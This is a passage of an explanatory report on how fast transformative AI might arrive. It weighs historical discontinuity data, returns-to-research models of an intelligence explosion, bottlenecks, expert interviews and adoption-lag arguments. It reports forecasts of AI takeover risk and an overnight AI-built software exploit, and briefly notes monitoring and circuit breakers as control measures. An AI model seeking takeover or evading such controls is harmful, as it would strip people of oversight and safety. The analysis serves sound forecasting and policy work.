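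The group measured the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least 10 years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. It also judged which jumps were robust, meaning that they clearly departed from a well-defined trend.

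Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least 10 years, and 12 (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Nuclear weapons caused the largest of these jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

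The 32% is too high to use as a general base rate, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It calls its figures a loose upper bound. A separate review of 50 technologies, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, estimated that about four, or 8%, would show a large, robust jump, and suggested that even this might be too many. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of 10 years or more. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that no argument the group has seen justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but it treats the question as open.

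The 10-year cut-off is a serious limitation for estimating warning time. Chess programs were about four years ahead of their trend in 2008, and the image-recognition system AlexNet was a few years ahead of its trend in 2012, but neither counted as a jump. In the earlier example, where the first clear sign appears 24 months before a dangerous capability, a two-year jump would use up the whole lead time. A low rate of century-long jumps is very weak evidence about how often these smaller ones occur.

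The causes of the jumps may be more informative than their number. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Similarly, a missile must travel extremely fast to reach another continent at all. Grace thinks somebody watching missile speeds rise could have predicted the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic.

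This supports Yudkowsky's claim that steady technical progress can have sudden effects, but it also suggests that people can sometimes see them coming, though only if they know where the threshold is. Physicists can calculate the speed a missile needs to cross an ocean, but nobody has a comparable figure for the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky said people could infer such thresholds from the smooth trends only if they had already watched the same thing happen on a few other planets.

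A jump can also be a sign that the pace of progress has changed. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, officials just surprised by a new system should also expect less time before the next one.

AI could also leave people short of time without any sudden jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still too steep to ski down safely. In Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. Officials facing the 27-month delay from the earlier example would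 finish with nine months to spare if they noticed as soon as AI reached the 20% mark. If they noticed a year later, they would finish three months too late.

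## The case that automated AI research would shorten the final stage

In 2023, Davidson's median estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% that it would take less than a year, and 20% that it would take more than ten years. These estimates predate most of the evidence about AI doing research. But one of his main reasons for taking short intervals seriously was that AI would do more and more of the work of improving AI, and this has begun. Chan and colleagues report that, with only broad human supervision, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August.

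People who expect automated research to shorten the final stage can accept most of what gradualists say about the years before it, including that progress might be steady and visible for a decade. They argue that the final stage need not resemble those years, because by then the research workforce would be growing every month.

### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI systems take over tasks that a company's researchers used to do, such as writing code and running experiments. The company can run many copies of the same system, so its effective research workforce grows and finds improvements in software sooner. Software here means everything about an AI system apart from the chips, including its algorithms, training methods and data. Better software makes each AI system a more capable researcher, or lets the same chips run more copies, so the effective workforce grows again. Chan and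 colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

The automated workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than current systems, which may be optimistic. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson allow that the first such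 systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until software improvements made them more efficient.

Chan and colleagues argue that more researchers should matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had only a tenth as many as they do now. The comparison is fair but leaves out chips, which would be plentiful for a company that lost most of its researchers but scarce for one that gained millions.

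Partial automation would speed up research much less than full automation. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the rest, research would go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. Most of the speed-up could therefore come late, as AI takes over the last few tasks, and an observer who saw only a modest acceleration halfway through could easily underestimate the acceleration still to come.

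### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the intelligence explosion Good described might not follow if new ideas became harder to find, depending on how much harder they became.

Forethought explains this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months to write them. If the doubling after that needs 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency would in theory become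 infinite after eight months.

Ideas become harder to find whether people or AI systems do the research. But when AI systems do it, the workforce doubles every time software efficiency doubles. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work as the last, and twice the workforce does it in the same time. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice the work and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, it needs more and progress slows down.

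The mathematics is short. Let *A* be the level of software and *L* the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate

**dA/dt = A^(1 − 1/r) × L**

Once AI does all of the research, doubling *A* doubles *L*, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* shows how the growth rate changes:

**growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)**

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. This is about 79% as long when *r* is 1.5 and 119% as long when *r* is 0.8. The table assumes, as in one of Forethought's examples, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

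| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 7 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 100% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 79% | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 63% | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Eth and Davidson guess, very roughly, that a 30-fold gain in software equals a year of frontier AI progress around 2025 from software, chips and spending combined. Ten doublings of software would then equal about two years of progress at that pace. With an *r* of 0.8, the first year's worth takes seven months and the second about 17, so the burst saves no time overall. With an *r* of 1.5, both years' worth take less than five months.

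Suppose the officials from the earlier example, who need 27 months to recognise and respond to a sign, treat full automation as their first sign of a dangerous capability that is two years away at the 2025 pace. They finish about two months late if *r* is 0.8 and almost two years late if it is 1.5. If the capability is one year away at that pace, it arrives within about seven months for every value of *r* in the table, so they finish at least 19 months late.

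### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and found a median of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed important improvements, such as new capabilities, and put *r* for AI at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this range to 0.5 to 2, because the data come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year, while a purely software-driven explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips.

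Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and no other obstacle appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation starts from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months.

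The 76% comes from a slightly different equation, in which progress need not rise in proportion to the number of researchers. With the values Chan and colleagues use, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because, as they acknowledge, researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the simpler equation and the same *r* of about 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months.

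In another respect, the calculation is cautious because it starts at today's pace, as if millions of new researchers made no immediate difference. Eth and Davidson expected full automation to soon cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. With a one-month doubling time and its other numbers unchanged, Chan and colleagues' calculation would reach ten times today's pace in less than three months. Reasonable changes to a single assumption can therefore move the result from about three months to almost two years.

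The data are also consistent with no explosion. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values of *r* below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, which is a crude proxy. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from growing compute, which would make *r* look too high. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make *r* look too low. An *r* above 1 is a serious possibility on this evidence, but nobody has measured the relevant quantity directly.

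### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of *r*, but *r* could fall as AI improves. Software on a fixed set of chips must have a physical limit, and near it even a great deal of research would achieve almost nothing. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since humans are only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

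A more immediate worry is that AI agents have mostly found the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and liken AI's contributions so far to low-hanging fruit. If they are right, the burst of improvements after a new agent arrives is poor evidence of the rate the agent can sustain.

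**Compute for experiments** is a harder problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A thousand times as many researchers would still have to share the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. It can do so quite easily in one version of their model, but compute is a hard bottleneck in the other, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

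Forethought replies that better software lets experiments use less compute and that researchers can learn a lot from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, better software won't relieve the compute shortage if experiments must keep up with frontier models, because it helps both in the same proportion. Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they don't. Companies have published too little about their experiments to show whether these limits would stop an explosion or only slow it, and both are plausible.

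**Data** may run short too. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. The method also suits AI research well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It works poorly in biology, where experiments are slow, noisy and expensive.

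A shortage of data might therefore confine the acceleration to certain fields instead of stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in abilities that are easy to check is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. This would give society longer to prepare for AI that transforms medicine or manufacturing. But anyone watching hospitals and factories for warning signs would see little change while AI quickly got better at writing software and improving itself.

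**Tasks that resist automation** would limit the speed-up to ten times if people still had to do the last 10% of the work, as calculated above. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Many researchers expect the last human contribution to be research taste, or judgement about which ideas are worth testing, but AI is catching up. When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on decisions about research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

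A single component that AI cannot improve could end a burst of progress. Suppose that training has two equally expensive parts, and that AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other. The total cost can fall by no more than half, however good AI becomes at the first part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think such spurts are likely. Chan and colleagues respond with theoretical work by Davidson and three co-authors, in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite the bottlenecks. That result depends on the speed of automation, and nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

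**Long training runs** limit how often companies can add a new model to the workforce. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span about two and a half years of progress, so companies could hardly sustain that pace without shortening their runs or improving models without retraining them. Eth and Davidson think companies could do both. If software made training 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much such workarounds can help.

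### How strong the loop is now

Another way to approach the question is to estimate the strength of the whole loop at once. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is

**return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1**

The return to research is the counterpart of *r*. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this term to 1. It measures the effect of software on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in the units of the formula. The remaining term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point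 on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this formula, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise research productivity at Anthropic by 15%.

In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The paper compares this with a 16-point rise in the index since February 2025, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. Even if the engineers were right, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it would need to sustain an acceleration by itself. A loop of that strength can still speed up progress while companies add staff and chips, so METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has nearly doubled does not imply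 that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

The comparison with 15% depends on uncertain growth rates, however. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9%, if research inputs grew as before. But research inputs may be growing much faster than they did, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

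The gain per point on the index also seems to be increasing. Survey respondents reported a fourfold gain, and Anthropic staff later reported a 12-fold gain. If the index rose by seven points or less between the two, each point increased the gain by at least 15% on average. But both figures are people's impressions of their own work, and research as a whole speeds up less than the human part of it.

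Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two co-authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write in a METR research note that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. Their model also has a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which would relieve some of the bottlenecks over several years.

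### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, divides the last stage into steps, each with its own bottlenecks. The first step ends with an automated coder, an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen mainly from AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. As AI takes over more coding, the company can run experiments faster, but only as fast as its compute allows.

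The second step leads from the automated coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Coding is no longer the obstacle in this step, so AI mainly needs better research taste. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding has already sped up research, how good the AI's taste is at the start, and how quickly that taste improves.

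After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Faster coding helps less and less because every experiment still needs chips, but better research taste gets more progress out of each experiment. Whether the doublings keep getting shorter depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is the same comparison as in *r*, with better taste in place of a larger workforce. In simulations with the model, outcomes range from superintelligence within months to progress stalling until more compute is available.

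The steps give earlier warning than the full automation of AI research. An official who waits for the Superhuman AI Researcher may have only months left. Acting when coding is fully automated would add the time it takes AI to acquire research taste, though that time could be short if AI's taste is already close to the human level, as the 64% figure suggests it may be for some decisions.

The model's structure is more useful than its dates. Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters. In February 2026, it predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. The AI Futures Project has since moved its own forecasts to much earlier dates.

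### What AI researchers think

Experts disagree most about how strongly technical obstacles would limit explosive growth in AI. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from leading AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and compute was the constraint they mentioned most often.

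Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One exception was a professor who described automated research as a huge search through the choices that go into building a model and saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. A PhD student disagreed, arguing that it is hard to train AI to have field-changing ideas because nobody can reliably recognise them in advance. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. One participant thought self-improvement was already happening and growing gradually, so people were wrong to picture a single day on which it starts to work.

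Each group had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Participants at the companies mentioned that deep believers often leave academia to join them. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, so the group may overrepresent those who take an explosion seriously.

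The interviews are also more than a year old. Some participants described the remaining progress as going from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. By mid-2026, leading models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but still did poorly on complex debugging. Predictions of steady gains in carrying out research have held up well so far, while the disagreement about original ideas remains unresolved.

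### Why a gradualist now warns of months

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay predicted years of visible change, gave public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months. The six to 18 months refers to when he thinks the danger could begin, not how long takeoff would last. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes an interview in which he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

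Two recent developments changed Christiano's mind about the speed. The first was a surge of AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He argued that the advances in mathematics in October 2026 alone surpassed those of the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but it also attracts far more money and attention because AI companies badly want to automate it. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a mathematician can check a proof without running a large experiment, and the need for large experiments is the bottleneck that might stop the loop in machine learning.

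The evidence from METR and Anthropic is a better response to this objection. Christiano reads it as showing that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled over the past six to 12 months, despite existing diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks. It does not show that the pace can go on to rise tenfold, which would require a much stronger feedback loop than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

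Christiano has changed the dates he predicts more than his theory, since his 2018 argument already allowed for explosive growth at the end. He told his interviewer that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. If his current view is right, most of the years of visible change that gradualists predicted have already passed.

His probabilities are a personal judgement. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that no quantitative model or set of similar past events can put a number on the risk of takeover. The six-to-18-month range still matters for planning a response. Officials who accepted the evidence on the day of the lecture and took 18 months to act, as in the earlier example, would finish a year late if the danger arrived after six months, and only just in time if it arrived after 18.

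## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the pace of change

Christiano's dates concern what AI systems will be able to do. Some researchers think such dates are a poor guide to when society will change, because people and organisations first have to put the new abilities to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

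*AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Its September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, predicts gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Whether a new model is impressive or disappointing is therefore not evidence for or against this view. It would count against the view if people and organisations were changing how they work much faster than they did with earlier technologies.

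### Why use lags behind ability

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits adapt. In an example from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank, language models led to AI code editors, individuals used the editors to make simple apps, and software may eventually become highly personalised. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not automatically speed up the rest.

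Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis warning system from the health-software company Epic shows why hospitals are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

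Liability has a similar effect, because malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those doctors had much weaker models than today's, so the figures show how slowly a cautious profession moved at that time rather than how it uses AI now.

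Organisations may also have to rearrange their work before a tool helps them much. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up a part of the job that was not the bottleneck. The bottleneck is often a regulation or the need for many organisations to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay is plainly harmful.

Finally, developers can learn some things only by watching people use a product. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, contrasts self-driving cars with the game-playing system AlphaZero. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to improve on real roads. In a debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra identified two reasons this kind of learning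 is slow: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Much of what a company knows is also not written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. And no society would allow experiments on medicines or economic policy to be run as rapidly as games of chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the usual evidence of rapid adoption. Curiosity drove much of ChatGPT's rapid rise to 100 million users, and the total apparently took another year to reach 200 million. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made an assisted hour about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

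### How factories adopted electricity

Electrification is the main historical case for long delays in adoption. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes American factories in which a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883.

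At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, owners divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, every machine had its own motor, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required. The table combines Devine's productivity figures with estimates of electricity's share of factory power from Devine and the economic historian David (1990).

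| Date | Share of factory machinery's power from electricity | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| About 1920 | 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year in the first two decades and 5.6% a year in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electricity accounted for a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity (measured across labour and capital together) from 1919 to 1929. About 36 years passed between the first electric factory machinery and the surge. Officials who needed 27 months to recognise and respond to a sign, as in the earlier example, would have had almost 34 years to spare.

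The delay had several causes, and only some of them apply to AI. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Damron found further causes in records from North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, so any owner who could switch stood to gain. But owners who had invested in water power were slower to switch, as were partnerships and individuals, who probably found it harder to raise money than corporations did. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

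A company can usually subscribe to AI over its existing internet connection, without knocking down a building or waiting for a power line. It may still have to reorganise its work, which was the slowest part of electrification. Electrification is therefore better evidence that there will be a delay than that the delay will last decades.

Steam also took a long time to affect national productivity figures. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830 because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 5% of a country's output and becomes 20% more productive in a year, national productivity rises by only 1%. AI could similarly transform programming well before national growth figures changed much.

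### What the 2026 restatement accepts

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capability does. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption.

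The tone has changed most on automated AI research. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they barely discussed self-improvement because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the AI system. They thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take the possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly.

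They doubt this because the gap between how well agents do tasks that a computer can check and how well they do open-ended ones is widening. When they gave frontier agents open-ended AI research to do, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with the evidence that AI already does a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, since much of that work consists of well-defined tasks. But a failed test shows only what agents could do on one date, and their ability to do research has been changing within months.

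The restatement also treats adoption delays as something people can change. Clinical trials take years, so faster drug discovery alone would not cure diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues next want to examine whether simulations or different regulatory procedures could make trials faster. If such reforms succeed, patients will benefit sooner, but institutions will have less time to adapt.

### Evidence from 2026

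If capability alone set the pace, discoveries should have sped up in every field where AI had become good at making them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such speedups in public records up to August. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit, rose most sharply. The last column of the table extends each 2026 count to a full year at the same rate.

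| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Many of the new flaws were minor, but in cURL the number rated above "low" severity rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. AI's exact share is uncertain because only 1.3% of Microsoft's entries and 11% of Firefox's carried any mark of AI involvement.

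METR quotes figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the number of disclosed security flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. This fits the idea that a discovery does little until someone uses it. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the gap may partly reflect that delay.

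The results in mathematics were less clear. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. The surge of results that Christiano described came two months later, so the August findings understate what has happened since.

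METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. It examined seven long-running measures, including how fast a chess program improved and how long it took to train a small language model. AI had contributed to two of them without visibly changing the trend. METR calls this something of a puzzle and suggests several explanations: people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, AI may find some problems easier than others, or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. If companies are keeping them secret, the public record is a poor guide to the pace inside those companies, which matters most for the research loop.

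Spending on AI points towards faster adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The latest rate is twice the top of the range Christiano guessed. Customers are buying AI very quickly, but revenue growth doesn't measure whether they have reorganised their work around it.

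Programmers seem to have gone further in adopting AI. In a study using data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR then ran a larger experiment, but so many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI that the results became unreliable (METR, 2026). Within about a year, many developers would not give up a tool that had slowed experts down. This is much faster than electrification, at least in a field where users can install a new tool in minutes and test its output at once.

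Faster adoption may not raise growth permanently. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Once everyone had one, output per hour was permanently higher but grew no faster than before. They consider AI's effect on innovation an open question. That effect may matter more for transformative change than how widely businesses adopt AI.

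### When the developer is also the user

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, most delays arise between the company that builds an AI system and the organisations that use it. When a company uses its own system to do AI research, most of these delays disappear. The company needs no regulator's permission to let a model write code, a failed experiment harms no patient, and the staff already know the tools. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it already works this way.

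*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* replies by separating faster improvement in models from wider effects on society, which depend on deployment and adoption. Its author suspects that better capabilities will remove fewer obstacles to adoption than people often assume. This is a good reply for hospitals and factories, since a company that doubled the pace of its research would still have to persuade a hospital to change its procedures. But it does not establish a similar delay inside AI companies, so capabilities could still arrive much sooner than outsiders expect.

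AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required people to redesign the jobs. Small companies or lightly regulated countries might also adopt it quickly and outcompete everyone else. A capable AI system might even help a manager redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not do. But AI would have much less effect on obstacles such as legal liability or the need for many organisations to agree.

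An executive quoted by Microsoft says that today's models can do more than people use them for, a gap he calls a "capability overhang". He sees this as a reason to doubt that deployment will be fast everywhere. But if the obstacles to adoption in some industry fell, companies there could use several years of improvements at once, and the change would look abrupt even though the technology had existed for some time.

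### Dangers that begin with the capability

Economic transformation needs millions of people to change how they work, but a serious attack may need only one group with access to a capable system. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They did this without reorganising anything, and an attacker with the same model could do so too.

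Narayanan and Kapoor answer that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Society can therefore limit what a system can do without first making it trustworthy. Developers and users can restrict its access, monitor it, or install circuit breakers that stop it when it goes outside set limits. The guide says this kind of control does not seem particularly hard. The restatement prioritizes resilience, or preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents, partly because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

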